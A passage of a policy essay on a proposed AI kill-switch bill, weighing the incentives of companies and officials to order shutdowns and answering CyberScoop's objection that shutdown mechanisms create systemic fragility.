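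Kennedy's approach avoids abuse by leaving the decision to companies, but a company doesn't bear all the harm its model does. In the earlier example, a needless stop cost $50 million and a justified one averted $950 million of harm, so stopping was worthwhile above a 5% chance of danger. If only $100 million of that harm would fall on the company, it does better to wait until the chance reaches 33%. Officials may instead act too early. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but who treats a needless stop as costing only $5 million, would act at 0.5%. These opposing incentives are a reason to let either the company or the government order a brief pause, and to require stronger evidence and outside review for anything longer.

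The last objection, made by CyberScoop, is that as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, a kill switch in the agents becomes a point of failure for the whole economy. The bill directs the department to consider this risk and the use of backup systems when it writes its rules, but it leaves a gap by not requiring customers to have a backup. However, a service that can't run without its model is fragile even without a kill switch, since an ordinary outage would also stop it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, argues in Lieu's press release that developers who can shut down their agents will be able to sell them for more sensitive work.

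CyberScoop would rather have Congress require adversarial testing and stronger security, and set clear liability rules. These measures would make emergencies rarer, and testing would also help find faults in the shutdown procedure. But none of them would stop a system that is already doing harm, so they would work better alongside a shutdown law than in place of one.
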